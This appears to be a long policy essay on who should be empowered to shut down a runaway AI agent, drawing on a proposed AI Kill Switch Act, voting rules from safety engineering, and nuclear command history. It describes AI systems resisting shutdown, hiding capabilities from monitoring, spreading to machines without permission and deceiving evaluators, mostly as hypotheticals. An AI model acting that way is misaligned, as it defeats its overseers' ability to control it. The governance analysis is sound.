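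A delegation almost certainly survives its author's incapacity. The doubt comes from private law, where a power of attorney traditionally lapsed when the person who gave it lost the capacity to make decisions, until legislatures created durable powers of attorney. A president's delegation differs because the power belongs to the office. The 2012 order that lets department heads use the Defense Production Act remained in force after Barack Obama, who signed it, left office. If a delegation survives its author's departure from office, it is hard to see why it would lapse while he is under anaesthetic. A delegation he signed while already confused would be much easier to challenge.

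The official who holds the shutdown power may also be unavailable. Under the Federal Vacancies Reform Act of 1998, the "first assistant" automatically takes over, as Kathleen Hicks did in December 2023, when a Senate-confirmed official dies, resigns or cannot do the job. The usual 210-day limit does not apply if the cause is sickness. Only the president can choose someone else, so if he is also impaired, the first assistant is the only successor available.

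A mistake in one of these lists can lead courts to block the decisions of whoever takes over. Just before leaving in April 2019, Homeland Security Secretary Kirstjen Nielsen amended the order of succession for disasters, when a secretary might be out of reach, but not the one for resignations. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded in 2020 that the next two acting secretaries had not been entitled to the job. Federal judges blocked or set aside policies made under one of them, Chad Wolf.

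British courts start from a more permissive rule. Since the *Carltona* case of 1943, they have treated a decision by a suitable official as the minister's own, even without a written delegation. But they make exceptions for grave powers. In 2020 the Supreme Court quashed Gerry Adams's convictions for trying to escape from detention in the 1970s, because a junior minister had made the detention order and the secretary of state had not considered it personally. An official's order to shut down a data centre could face the same challenge, though probably long after the emergency.

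### Eisenhower's nuclear instructions

In May 1957 President Dwight Eisenhower authorised a few senior commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons without asking him, though the detailed instructions were not finished until the end of 1959. Officials were worried about a surprise attack that killed the president or cut his communications. His health was also a concern, since he had a heart attack in 1955 and a mild stroke in November 1957.

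The National Security Archive has published the declassified documents. A commander could act only in response to an attack on the United States or on major American forces abroad, and only when there was clearly no time for a decision by the president or someone empowered to act for him. The authority lasted only until the commander could reach one of them.

Eisenhower was uneasy about putting this on paper and feared that somebody down the chain of command might do something foolish. In January 1961 McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to his successor, John F. Kennedy, warned that a commander who could not reach the president "could start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative". Bundy meant that a broken telephone line at either end would be enough to meet the most important condition. Kennedy still left the instructions in force.

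Later instructions had a different fault. By 1968 they called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if an attack had killed the president or nobody could find him, whichever country had attacked and even if the attack was conventional. In October 1968 President Lyndon Johnson approved changes that allowed a response against one country alone and ended the nuclear response to a conventional attack. Someone planning for an absent leader is tempted to decide the response as well as who will choose it, before knowing what has happened.

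Eisenhower was willing to delegate even this decision, but no commander ever used the authority, so the episode does not show that delegating it was safe. Suspending an AI agent's accounts is far easier to delegate, but keeping the delegation secret would work poorly, because Eisenhower's instructions went to officers who already obeyed him, while an AI order may go to a private company that has never heard of the official giving it.

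### The AI Kill Switch Act, clause by clause

Congress can also leave out the president and give the decision directly to a department head, as H.R. 9917, the AI Kill Switch Act, would do. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026. It was still in the Homeland Security Committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). House Democrats elected Lieu chair of their caucus on 18 November, and he wants the bill passed before the new Congress meets in January.

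Under the bill, the homeland security secretary would act "through the Director" of the department's cybersecurity agency, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, neither of whom has a veto. The president has no part in the decision, so his coma would not delay it. The bill names no deputy for the secretary, but existing law partly fills the gap. The secretary can delegate functions within the department, and if he is disabled, the deputy secretary takes over, then the under secretary for management. The bill would be clearer if it confirmed that these rules apply to emergency orders and allowed the secretary to act when the officials he must consult cannot be found.

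The text before the U.S. House of Representatives lists four kinds of "covered incident". One is a loss of control, broadly defined. The others are interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, a system hiding its abilities or actions from monitoring, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage.

Before issuing an emergency order, the secretary must determine that an incident "has occurred". This is easy in the invented case, because an agent that opens accounts on outside machines is already pursuing a goal its developer did not intend. It is harder when a system is dangerous but has not yet done anything. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which backs the bill, described the bill as empowering the government to act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm", in a statement published with the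 Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The bill uses the phrase "credible risk" in the part about the graduated controls that companies might have to build, but not in the clause on emergency orders.

**Testing.** An incident does not count if it happens during red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws, or "other structured testing". The sponsors cite the Hugging Face attack as a reason for the bill, but Broadband Breakfast points out that the attack began inside an OpenAI security test with an unreleased model. Government lawyers could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, and that the models had left it. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so officials could end up arguing over its meaning during an emergency.

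The bill covers only companies that offer others a system costing more than $100 million in computing power to develop and that earned at least $500 million "from such technology" in the previous calendar year. If "such technology" means the particular system, a model released this year would be exempt, however dangerous, because it earned nothing last year. The secretary could correct this by rule, since the bill requires the department to update its definitions every year.

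This clause also probably leaves out the company that matters most in the invented case, a cloud provider that only rents machines to the agent. The secretary may give orders to the "covered entity at issue", which is the developer, and the developer has already stopped every copy it controls.

The emergency order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. It can require the company to stop the model from answering, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or shut the system down. The department must consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when it writes its general rules, but the bill does not repeat that duty for an emergency order. The company must preserve the model's weights, which makes a later restart possible, and its activity records. It must also warn users as far as practicable and confirm that it has complied.

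The company has 48 hours to petition the secretary to reconsider, but the petition does not suspend the order. If the secretary does not reply within five days, the petition is automatically refused. The company can also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. These terms suit an emergency, since a company cannot keep a dangerous system running by filing a petition. They are less suitable when the order is a mistake, because if the secretary who signed it fell ill and nobody else took up the petition, it would be refused without review.

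The bill sets no expiry date for orders and no procedure for lifting them. The secretary must report to Congress on each order but has no deadline for doing so. A time limit like the one on Britain's emergency regulations would force someone to review each order, even if the official who issued it were in hospital.

Defying an emergency order could cost a company up to $20 million a day, after notice and a hearing. A violation caused by a technical defect does not count if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. A company whose shutdown switch failed during an emergency might therefore pay nothing, even though the bill is meant to guarantee that the switch works.

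### Whether an impaired president could overrule the secretary

A confused president is more of a problem for this bill than an unconscious one, because he can still dismiss a cabinet secretary immediately, without a reason or any formal procedure. Lawyers have long disagreed about whether a president can himself make a decision that Congress has assigned to a secretary, but in practice he can usually settle the matter by dismissing the secretary. In 1833 the law let the treasury secretary, William Duane, decide whether to move the government's deposits out of the Bank of the United States. When Duane refused to move them, President Andrew Jackson replaced him with Roger Taney, who moved them.

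Officials who refuse an order can also be replaced quickly. On 20 October 1973, Nixon's attorney general and deputy attorney general both refused to dismiss the Watergate special prosecutor and left office. The solicitor general, next in line, carried out the order that evening.

Before the secretary signs the order, one phone call from the president might be enough to stop it. Once signed, the order would bind the company until a successor withdrew it, even if the president dismissed the secretary. The successor would normally be the deputy secretary, who might also refuse to withdraw it. So a secretary who doubts the president's judgement has good reason to sign early and to brief the deputy.

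The president could still phone the company and tell it to ignore the order. The company's lawyers would have to weigh a $20 million daily penalty against the likelihood that the president's own administration would collect it. If the company wanted to keep its product running, the call would give it an excuse to do so.

### Rival proposals

Other bills would put the decision elsewhere, or would make it at a different time.

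| Proposal | Main provision | When it would apply | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland security secretary can order a slowdown or shutdown | After a covered incident | In a House committee |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Developers must install a way for people to shut systems down | Built in beforehand, for use in an emergency | Blocked in the Senate in September |
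| SAFE AI Act | Commerce secretary can issue emergency halting orders | When a model poses a serious and immediate danger | Discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act | Developers need approval to release an advanced model | Before release | Newly introduced in the Senate |

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, tried to pass the Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent, which a single objection defeats, and fellow Republican Rand Paul objected. According to Giella (2026), in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, the bill would require developers to build in a shutdown capability. This requirement is useful, but it does not settle who may order a reluctant or leaderless company to use that capability.

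The SAFE AI Act, sponsored by Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, comes closer to filling the gaps in Lieu's bill. Jacobs promised "targeted emergency authority to stop dangerous models" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). An official could use this authority when a model is dangerous, before it causes harm. That also makes the authority easier to abuse, since a danger is harder to disprove than an incident.

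Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that the commerce secretary would get the power to stop a model almost at once, while most of the act's other measures would not take effect for 18 months. Those measures include placing government evaluators inside AI companies, who could tell the secretary whether a danger was real. For more than a year, the secretary might have the power to stop a model without the evaluators' advice.

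The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff of California, would create a licensing system. An official's absence would do little damage under that system, because a model would stay out of use until it was approved. Licensing would help less if a model already in use started to misbehave at night.

If Congress passed both the Kill Switch Act and the SAFE AI Act, two secretaries could each order a stop. That would make it easier to reach one of them at 03:00, but they might give a company conflicting instructions. Neither proposal would be much use without a rule on whose order prevails.

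British ministers rejected an amendment that would have created a specific power to shut down AI in an emergency. They could still use the Civil Contingencies Act, but someone would have to write the regulations during the crisis. Officials could draft them now without a new law.

### The case against such powers

Paul objected that Congress might kill innovation by acting before anybody understood the technology, according to Anadolu Agency's *ABD Senatosunda "yapay zeka acil kapatma tuşu" yasa tasarısının oylanması talebi engellendi*. This is a better argument against licensing than against an emergency order, which costs a company nothing until an official uses it. Supporters of the Kill Switch Act think it would speed the industry up. "Brakes are the reason cars go fast," said Mark Beall, who leads the AI Policy Network, in the sponsors' press release. Customers may trust a system more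 if someone can stop it, but they may hesitate to build a business on one that an official can switch off without warning.

Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates prefers mandatory monitoring. He told NBC News that AI systems had not reached the point where they "autonomously grab computers and can't be shut down", Giella reports. He is partly right, because OpenAI's agents did break into other organisations' computers in 2026, but people could still stop them. A delegation is still needed, because the cloud provider in the invented case already knows how to stop the agent and lacks only an order.

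The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) calls the usual rogue-AI scenarios science fiction and argues that a mandatory switch would cause disaster. The danger is real, but it probably comes more from government shutdown orders than from the switch, since companies can already turn their models off. A legal duty to obey such orders gives criminals a reason to forge them, and each additional person who can issue them is another target for impersonation or threats.

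The strongest objection is that the power could be abused. In June the administration used a law that fit poorly to shut down the newest models of a company it was already fighting. A power written for that purpose would make such a shutdown easier to defend in court. But the Kill Switch Act requires a listed incident and a report to Congress, while the June letter needed neither. The sponsors present the bill as an answer to the Fable 5 episode, though the secretary might not have been able to use it then, because the jailbreak came from researchers probing the model's safeguards, which looks like the testing the bill excludes. A secretary determined to act might still have called the jailbreak a loss of control, because the bill defines that term loosely.

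In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) criticize lawmakers for leaving unclear who can order a shutdown, what it would shut off and when it would be justified. Most of these objections weaken as the power gets narrower. Misusing an authority to freeze named accounts for a day would do much less harm than misusing a broad authority to shut down dangerous AI.

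### A delegation for the invented case

The model below assumes a law that lets the head of government order a company to stop hosting a runaway agent, and lets him delegate that power. The times and limits are suggestions that would need testing.

| Term | Wording |
|---|---|
| Holders, in order | The minister responsible for AI emergencies; the interior minister; the head of the national cyber security agency; that agency's duty director |
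| Passing down | Each holder has ten minutes to answer before the decision passes to the next |
| Trigger | The duty director records, on evidence from the developer or the host, that an AI agent is outside its developer's control, is using machines without permission, and will probably spread or do serious harm within 24 hours |
| Permitted actions | Order a host to suspend the agent's accounts, disconnect the machines it uses and preserve their data |
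| Excluded actions | Disconnecting a whole provider, region or network; cutting power; restarting a system |
| Head of government | Officials inform him at once but do not need his consent |
| Length of an order | 24 hours, renewable only by a minister, in writing and with reasons |
| Cancellation | In writing through the cabinet secretariat, which informs the host; cancelling the delegation does not cancel an order already made |
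| Length of the delegation | One year, continuing for 30 days after a new head of government takes office |
| Publication | The full text, with a telephone number that hosts can call to check an order |

The trigger does not depend on the leader's health, so nobody has to decide at 03:00 whether he is fit after his fall. The engineers call the duty director, who records the trigger at 03:10 and calls the minister on the flight. He doesn't answer, and at 03:20 the decision passes to the interior minister. She asks what the order would stop and which customers it might affect, and signs it at 03:40. The provider's night manager checks the published text, calls the number and suspends the accounts by about 04:00. That leaves four hours for engineers to check that the agent has stopped.

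At 04:30 the head of government phones the provider and tells it to restore the accounts. The manager can refer him to the secretariat without judging his condition. The clerk there asks him to put the instruction in writing and reads it back to him. This slows him down, but he can still cancel the order if he insists, because he keeps that power until an incapacity procedure removes it. If the interior minister thinks he is wrong, she has to start that procedure.

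The order also has no force over a foreign provider. If the agent moves abroad at 05:00, the delegation is no use and the government has to ask another country for help.

If neither minister nor the agency's head had answered, the duty director could have signed the order alone at 03:40. One person would then have declared the emergency and chosen the response, with nobody checking either decision. That is tolerable for accounts that a provider can restore within a few hours, but not for anything on the excluded list.

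## How many people must agree to stop or restart

Under the model delegation, the duty director can cut the agent off by signing alone. The delegation could instead require two signatures, or signatures from any two people on a list of three. This requirement, called the agreement rule, affects both how often a dangerous system keeps running and how often officials stop a harmless one.

### Hierarchies and polyarchies

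Economists have studied the same problem in firms that accept or reject projects. Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, asked how the arrangement of decision-makers affects which projects are accepted, given that people sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones. In a hierarchy, every level must approve a project, while in a polyarchy any one person can accept it, even after a colleague has rejected it. A hierarchy therefore accepts fewer bad projects than a polyarchy, but also fewer good ones.

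The decision to stop an AI system can be analyzed like the decision to accept a project. If a duty director must persuade a minister, who must then persuade the head of government, the three form a hierarchy, and one unconscious person blocks the order. If any of the three may act alone, they form a polyarchy, and one confused person can issue a wrong order.

*Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) adds committees, which accept a project when at least *k* of their *n* members approve. A committee accepts the same projects as an *n*-level hierarchy when *k* equals *n*, and the same projects as a polyarchy when *k* is one. A committee takes more of people's time than a hierarchy because every member examines every project, while the top of a hierarchy sees only those that the lower levels approved.

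Consulting more people also takes longer. By Sah and Stiglitz's calculation, three people who each need five minutes to explain what they know will take 15 minutes on a conference call, or 30 if they call one another in pairs. Five people will take 25 minutes on a conference call or 100 in pairs, which is more than a quarter of a six-hour decision window.

The model assumes that members want the same thing and differ only in judgement, so it does not apply to a minister with a stake in the company.

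### Voting in industrial safety systems

Refineries and chemical plants have automatic systems that halt a process when sensors detect danger, which Feldgoise and colleagues cite as an established kind of kill switch. The engineers who design these systems decide how many sensors must "vote" for a shutdown. Kenexis' *Comparison of Voting Arrangements in SIS* (2018), a guide from an engineering consultancy, gives an example with identical sensors.

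| Voting rule | Chance of no trip when one is needed | False trips, compared with one sensor |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 3.3% | The same |
| Either of two | 0.14% | Twice as many |
| Both of two | 6.6% | About 1 for every 1,550 |
| Two of three | 0.43% | About 1 for every 500 |

Two-out-of-three voting is better than a single sensor at both shutting down when needed and avoiding false trips, because it still works if one sensor never votes to shut down or always does. It costs more than the other arrangements, but Kenexis describes it as popular where a plant needs a high level of safety and few false trips.

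### The formula and a worked case

Let *p* be the probability that one person orders a stop, and suppose that each of *n* people decides independently. The probability that at least *k* of them order it is

P(*k*, *n*) = Σ C(*n*, *j*) × *p*^*j* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *j*), summed from *j* = *k* to *j* = *n*

where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* people from *n*. The same sum gave the odds of collecting eight Cabinet signatures under the Twenty-Fifth Amendment.

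The probabilities in this example are invented. Each of three deciders is reachable and fit with probability 0.8. A decider who is reachable and fit orders a stop with probability 0.9 in a real emergency and 0.1 in a false alarm. The probability *p* that a given decider orders a stop is therefore 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 in a real emergency and 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 in a false alarm. If one order is enough, a stop fails to happen in a real emergency only when none of the three orders it, so the probability of a stop is 1 − 0.28³ = 0.978. If at least two must order it, the probability is 3 × 0.72² × 0.28 + 0.72³ = 0.809.

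| Agreement rule | Real emergencies stopped | False alarms that lead to a stop |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 72.0% | 8.0% |
| Any one of three | 97.8% | 22.1% |
| Two of three | 80.9% | 1.8% |
| All three | 37.3% | 0.05% |

The last row also applies to the chain of duty director, minister and head of government. That chain would miss more than six in ten real emergencies, although each person in it is fairly reliable.

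Requiring two of three people to agree again beats relying on one person on both counts, but by much less than in the chemical plant, where it cut missed trips to about an eighth. Here it cuts missed emergencies only from 28 to 19 per cent. Redundancy works when failures rarely coincide, and people who each fail 28 per cent of the time will often fail together. If officials could reach each decider only half the time, two of three would stop 43 per cent of real emergencies, while one person would stop 45 per cent.

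### What a missed emergency costs

Whether to let any one of three people order a stop or require two to agree depends on how common false alarms are and how much harm each kind of error does. Suppose one alarm in ten is real. Out of 1,000 alarms, letting any one person order a stop would stop about 17 more real emergencies than requiring two, and about 183 more harmless systems. Letting one person decide is better only if a missed emergency does more than about 10.8 times (183 ÷ 17) as much harm as a wrongful stop.

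The answer depends heavily on how many alarms are real. If half were real, the break-even figure would drop to 1.2, and if only one in a hundred were, it would rise to about 119. A government that wants to let one person act can therefore strengthen the case for doing so by improving detection.

The best rule depends on the ratio between the extra harm from missing an emergency and the harm from a wrongful stop, so a large emergency does not by itself justify a stricter or a looser rule. Suppose a runaway agent would do 20 units of harm and stopping it does one. Missing the emergency does 19 more units of harm than stopping the agent, and a wrongful stop does one, so it is better to let any one of three people stop it. If stopping it does five units of harm because hospitals use the same servers, the ratio is 15 to 5, and requiring two of three is better. Requiring all three makes sense only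 when a wrongful stop does more than about 2.7 times the extra harm of missing an emergency, which might be true of cutting a country's power.

These figures treat an unfit decider as absent, but a confused leader may still take part in the decision. If one of the three demands a stop at every alarm, a rule that lets any one of them order a stop will stop every harmless system, while a rule that requires two will stop 15 per cent of them. If one of the three always refuses, the rule that requires two produces a stop in only 52 per cent of real emergencies, because both of the others must agree.

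### More people, or better cover

Adding people helps if the number of required approvals also rises. If any one of ten officials could order a stop, they would stop a harmless system in 57 per cent of false alarms. Sah and Stiglitz show that a bigger committee should require more approvals, though the requirement should grow more slowly than the committee. Requiring two of five officials to approve would stop the system in 97.6 per cent of real emergencies, almost the same as letting any one of three order a stop, and would reduce wrongful stops from 22.1 to 5.4 per cent of false alarms.

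Substitutes have a similar effect. Suppose each of the three seats has two stand-ins who are as easy to reach as the original holder. Somebody then fills each seat 99.2 per cent of the time, and a two-of-three rule leads to a stop in 96.8 per cent of real emergencies and 2.8 per cent of false alarms. But a government has to train nine people and allow time for the calls.

The model delegation passes the decision to the next person on the list only when someone fails to answer. A refusal is final, so the rule protects better against absence than against bad judgement. With three names on the list, it would lead to a stop in 89.3 per cent of real emergencies and 9.9 per cent of false alarms.

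Safety engineers often count silence as a vote to stop. Kenexis, for example, describes circuits that shut the plant down when they lose power. If an unreachable official counted as voting for a stop, a rule requiring two of three votes would catch 98.2 per cent of real emergencies and stop 19.1 per cent of harmless systems, slightly better on both measures than letting any one of three officials order a stop. But a telephone failure would then be enough to stop a healthy system, just as a missed message would stop chips that need regular messages to keep running.

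### When one event removes everyone

Like the Cabinet calculation, these figures assume that people fail independently. A common-cause failure, one event that disables several people at once, can cancel the benefit of having several. Rausand and Lundteigen make this point about machines in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*. The three officials might be on the same aircraft or depend on the same telephone network.

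Suppose that in 10 per cent of emergencies a single event makes every official who can order a stop unavailable. A rule that lets any one of three officials order a stop would then work in 0.9 × 97.8 = 88.0 per cent of emergencies, and a rule that requires two of five would work in 87.9 per cent. Adding more officials exposed to the same event could not raise either figure above 90 per cent. Adding one official in another city with a satellite telephone would help more than adding several in the same building.

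Shared errors can also cause wrongful stops. Ye (2020), in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae*, explains that engineers commonly assume a fixed share of component failures will affect every component at once. When a shutdown needs two or more votes, independent false votes coincide so rarely that shared failures cause almost all false shutdowns. People make independent errors too often to ignore them in this way, but shared errors still matter a great deal. Requiring a second official's approval therefore gives much less protection when both officials rely on the same information. If forged logs convinced every available official in one false alarm out of twenty, the rate of wrongful stops under a two-of-three rule would rise from 1.8 to 6.2 per cent.

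### Always and never

People who control nuclear weapons have argued about this balance for decades. In his Senate testimony, *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, Feaver (2017) said that the weapons must always be usable on a president's valid order, even after a devastating attack, and must never go off by accident or without authority. Measures that help with one requirement can weaken the other. For example, delegating launch authority in advance, as Eisenhower did, makes retaliation more certain but an unauthorised launch more likely. Feaver sees "no single optimal solution" because the right balance changes with technology and the threat, so officials have to keep adjusting it.

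The comparison with AI has limits. In Feaver's dilemma, people authorise an act that cannot be undone. When an AI suspension is easy to reverse, there is reason to lean further towards "always" than anyone would for a missile.

Making it too hard or too easy to stop a system encourages people to bypass the controls. Feaver describes a "paradox of control", in which superiors impose tight restrictions and subordinates respond with workarounds that the superiors may not know about. An engineer who needs three signatures to stop a server may keep a private way to stop it without them. Ye warns that industrial operators who have seen too many false trips (unnecessary shutdowns) lose trust in the safety system and may bypass it. Each false trip also requires a restart, which gives people another chance to make a mistake.

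### One person to pause, two to continue

Feaver thinks the best reforms give decision-makers more time. In an AI emergency, a short pause gives them that time. Any one of the three decision-makers could order a two-hour pause, which would lapse unless two of them agreed to extend it.

The pause helps only if people use the two hours to make the officials easier to reach or better informed. Otherwise, the combined rule would keep 0.978 × 0.809 = 79 per cent of real emergencies stopped, slightly fewer than a two-of-three vote would have stopped at the outset. Suppose the pause gives staff time to find people and check the logs, so that each official is available with probability 0.95 and judges correctly with probability 0.95. If the second vote is also independent of the first, the officials keep 95 per cent of real emergencies stopped. They still pause 22 per cent of harmless systems for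 two hours, but extend the pause for only about one harmless system in 700.

In the invented case, the duty director could order the pause at 03:10, before ringing any minister, and the provider could suspend the accounts by about 03:30. The interior minister would add the second signature at 03:40, which would extend the order to 24 hours. The agent would be off the provider's machines half an hour earlier than under the model delegation.

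The rule is weakest at 05:10, when the pause would lapse if the duty director had found nobody to confirm it. An attack on communications could prevent the director from reaching anyone. The rule could let one person renew the pause if a log shows unanswered calls to everyone else on the list. It should not let that person renew it after the others have answered and refused, or order a new pause on the same evidence, because one person could then extend a two-hour pause to a week.

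### Whether restarting should need more agreement

On 11 September 2001 an operations manager grounded civilian flights across the United States, and two days later the transportation secretary reopened the airspace. There are good reasons to make AI systems similarly harder to restart than to stop. The system may deceive the people judging whether it is safe, and once restarted it may spread so far that nobody can stop it a second time. The company that owns it also usually wants it running again.

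Applying the formula to restarts supports this. Suppose each decider approves restarting a safe system with probability 0.9 and a still-dangerous one with probability 0.1. With a day to reach all three people, requiring two approvals would allow 97.2 per cent of safe restarts and 2.8 per cent of dangerous ones. Requiring all three would allow only 0.1 per cent of dangerous restarts, but would also block more than a quarter of safe ones. The signatories should rely on different evidence, such as the developer's tests for one and an outside laboratory's for another.

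But a strict restart rule works badly with a loose stopping rule. If one alarm in ten is real, letting any one of three people stop the system will lead to about 297 stops in 1,000 alarms, about 199 of them mistaken. Requiring unanimity to restart would then keep many healthy systems off. The two-hour pause largely avoids this problem because it ends if nobody confirms it. Under the more favourable assumptions above, almost all stops confirmed by two people are responses to real emergencies, so a strict restart rule would keep few healthy systems off.

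The AI Kill Switch Act, a U.S. House bill, would let one secretary decide both when to stop an AI system and when to restart it. If the secretary did not answer a company's petition, the system would stay off. That default is reasonable for a model that writes advertising copy but could be deadly for one that a hospital relies on.

Even a correct decision to stop a model may endanger patients every hour it remains in force, for example if hospitals use the model to check prescriptions or a grid operator uses it to balance supply. If restarting needs three signatures, and each signatory can be reached 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all three are available only 51 per cent of the time.

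Officials can avoid much of the difficulty by distinguishing between restoring the service and restarting the suspect model. One person should be able to move a hospital to a backup or an earlier version of the software, since neither brings the dangerous system back. If there is no backup, two people could allow the model to run for that hospital alone, cut off from the internet, for a few hours at a time. One should understand the AI and the other should be responsible for the patients. Reopening the model to everyone would still require the stricter rule. The American government took a similar approach when it restored access to Mythos 5 in stages.

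The objection to any hospital exception is that people will exploit it. A company could sell a risky model to hospitals partly to make it hard to keep shut down, and a runaway agent might spread to machines that doctors need. Limiting the exception to an isolated copy removes most of the benefit of exploiting it, because the company's other customers would stay cut off and the agent could not reach its outside accounts.

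Before signing a stop, officials should find out whether there is a backup and a way to isolate the model. If there is neither, they should require two people to agree to the stop, even if one is enough for an ordinary pause.

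## Preventing misuse by an unfit leader or a deputy

A rule that requires two signatures limits what one unfit official can do, but a head of government can often dismiss whoever refuses to sign. A confused leader who is still giving orders might restart a dangerous AI system or forbid a shutdown that everyone around him thinks necessary. His staff may then want to ignore him or declare him unfit. An ambitious deputy could do the same to a healthy leader, so rules that make it easier to resist an unfit leader can also make a coup easier.

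### Major Hering's question, 1973

In 1973, Harold Hering, an Air Force major who had flown rescue missions in Vietnam, was training to launch nuclear missiles. According to Bunk's *What if the President Ordering a Nuclear Attack isn't Sane?*, he asked his instructor how he could know that a launch order "came from a sane president". The Air Force took him off the course and told him the answer was beyond his "need to know". He appealed for two years, but lost his career and became a truck driver. In Slate's *An Unsung Hero of the Nuclear Age* (2011), he said he had never meant to disobey a lawful order and would ask the question again.

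A launch officer can use codes to check that an order came from the president, but not that the president is thinking clearly. At a Senate hearing in 2017, the former Pentagon official Brian McKeon said the system is designed to leave that judgement to the defence secretary and the most senior generals, rather than to a 23-year-old lieutenant. Robert Kehler, a retired general who had commanded the nuclear forces, said he would have refused an illegal order. If he had doubts, he would have said "I have a question about this" and that he was not ready to proceed. Asked what would happen next, he said he did not know. McKeon thought the president could replace the commander or the secretary, and that this would cause a constitutional crisis.

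Their answer covers illegal orders better than irrational ones, because a confused president may give a lawful order. In the invented case, the cloud provider's night manager is in Hering's position, and he cannot assess the head of government's fitness by phone. Under the model delegation, he answers easier questions, such as whether the instruction came through the cabinet secretariat.

### Schlesinger's instruction, August 1974

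In the last days of Richard Nixon's presidency, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly told the armed forces to send him any White House order that had not come through him. He later recalled saying that such an order was "not to be acted upon", according to the OSD Historical Office's *Two Presidents, Three Secretaries of Defense*, a chapter of the Pentagon's official history. He said he wanted to protect the chain of command. Nixon resigned without giving any order that would have tested the instruction.

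Newspapers reported it two weeks later, and the new president, Gerald Ford, was stunned to learn that Schlesinger was the source. Ford thought Schlesinger had stabbed the armed forces "in the back" by suggesting that commanders might join in illegal action, and he called this conduct "inexcusable". Ford dismissed him in November 1975, after further quarrels.

Schlesinger may never have given the instruction. History News Network's *The Fast One James Schlesinger Pulled on the Media* argues that no document or other official supports his account. The surviving messages to commanders from that week are routine, though General Bruce Palmer, who received one, found it "insulting to our uniformed men and women". Troy (2017), in *The Most Patriotic Act of Treason in American History?*, replies that most historians believe Schlesinger and that nobody would have written down such an order. That would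 explain the lack of a document, but not why no one who received the instruction has confirmed it.

If Schlesinger did give the instruction, its legality depends on what he meant to do with the orders he intercepted. Military orders normally go through the defence secretary, so insisting on that route changed little. But the OSD Historical Office's *Reviving Strength Amidst Turbulence* describes a scheme in which Schlesinger could also cancel orders, and no law gives a defence secretary a veto over the president.

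### General Milley, January 2021

On 8 January 2021, two days after supporters of President Donald Trump attacked the Capitol, House Speaker Nancy Pelosi phoned General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, to ask whether Trump could launch nuclear weapons. In a memorandum for Congress, *General Milley's 8 January phone call with Speaker Pelosi* (Milley, 2021), Milley recalled telling her that only the president could order a launch, but "he doesn't launch them alone". He then gathered senior officers to go over the procedures, and told the acting defence secretary, Christopher Miller, about the call.

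*Trump Should Not Be Able to Use Nuclear Weapons Due to Unfitness* (2021), from the Office of Senator Edward Markey, records that Markey and Representative James McGovern, both Democrats, asked Miller and Milley to pledge to reject any order from Trump to use nuclear weapons. Milley's memorandum contains no such pledge, and he told senators that he was "not qualified to determine the mental health of the president".

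The dispute over Gen. Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, is mainly about what he told the officers. He reportedly said, "No matter what you're told, you do the procedure," and added that he was part of it, according to *The Military Role in Nuclear Command and Control* (Arms Control Today, 2021). By law the chairman is outside the chain of command, though Defense Department guidelines include him in the discussion before an attack (Greenberg and Jacobson, *Did Gen. Mark Milley overstep on nuclear launch meeting, call to China?*, 2021). Milley maintained that a conference including the chairman is required to verify the president's order. If he was right, he only reminded the officers of an existing step, but if a president may skip the conference, he gave an adviser the means to delay an order. Former vice president Dick Cheney had said that the president "doesn't have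 to check with anybody," in remarks quoted by Slate. The governing documents are classified, so outsiders cannot tell whether the conference is required.

Milley had also called his Chinese counterpart on 30 October and 8 January to reduce the risk of war. He testified that he coordinated both calls with the defence secretaries' staffs, according to Axios' *Milley says top Trump officials knew of calls to Chinese counterpart* (2021). In January 2025 a later defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, withdrew Milley's security detail and suspended his clearance. Michigan Public (2025) reported that an inspector general would also look into Milley's conduct, and that Hegseth's chief of staff said undermining the chain of command was "corrosive to our national security".

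On the public evidence, Milley's conduct is easier to defend than Schlesinger's because Milley relied on an existing procedure and told his civilian superior the same day.

### For and against resisting

The safety case for resisting an order is that explaining it takes a president a few minutes, while a mistaken launch could kill millions of people. Cutting off a whole country's network would do less harm but is also hard to undo.

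At the 2017 hearing, the political scientist Peter Feaver distinguished between two situations. When the military wakes the president to warn of an attack, he has very little time and the system should carry out his decision. When the president wakes the military, perhaps in a rage, there is time for many people to ask why. Similarly, if a head of government rings at 4 a.m. demanding a national shutdown and no engineer has reported a problem, there is time to question him first. If the engineers woke him, delay may do more damage than a poor decision.

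But Schlesinger and Milley were unelected, unlike the presidents they served. At the hearing, Senator Marco Rubio warned against "bunker lawyers" who might disobey any order they disagreed with. An official may conclude that a president is mad when the two merely disagree, and if the official resists in secret, nobody can correct the mistake. Officials can also be wrong, as Henry Kissinger's group was about Soviet intentions in October 1973. Neither Schlesinger nor Milley had to stop an order, so their actions don't show that resistance prevents disasters.

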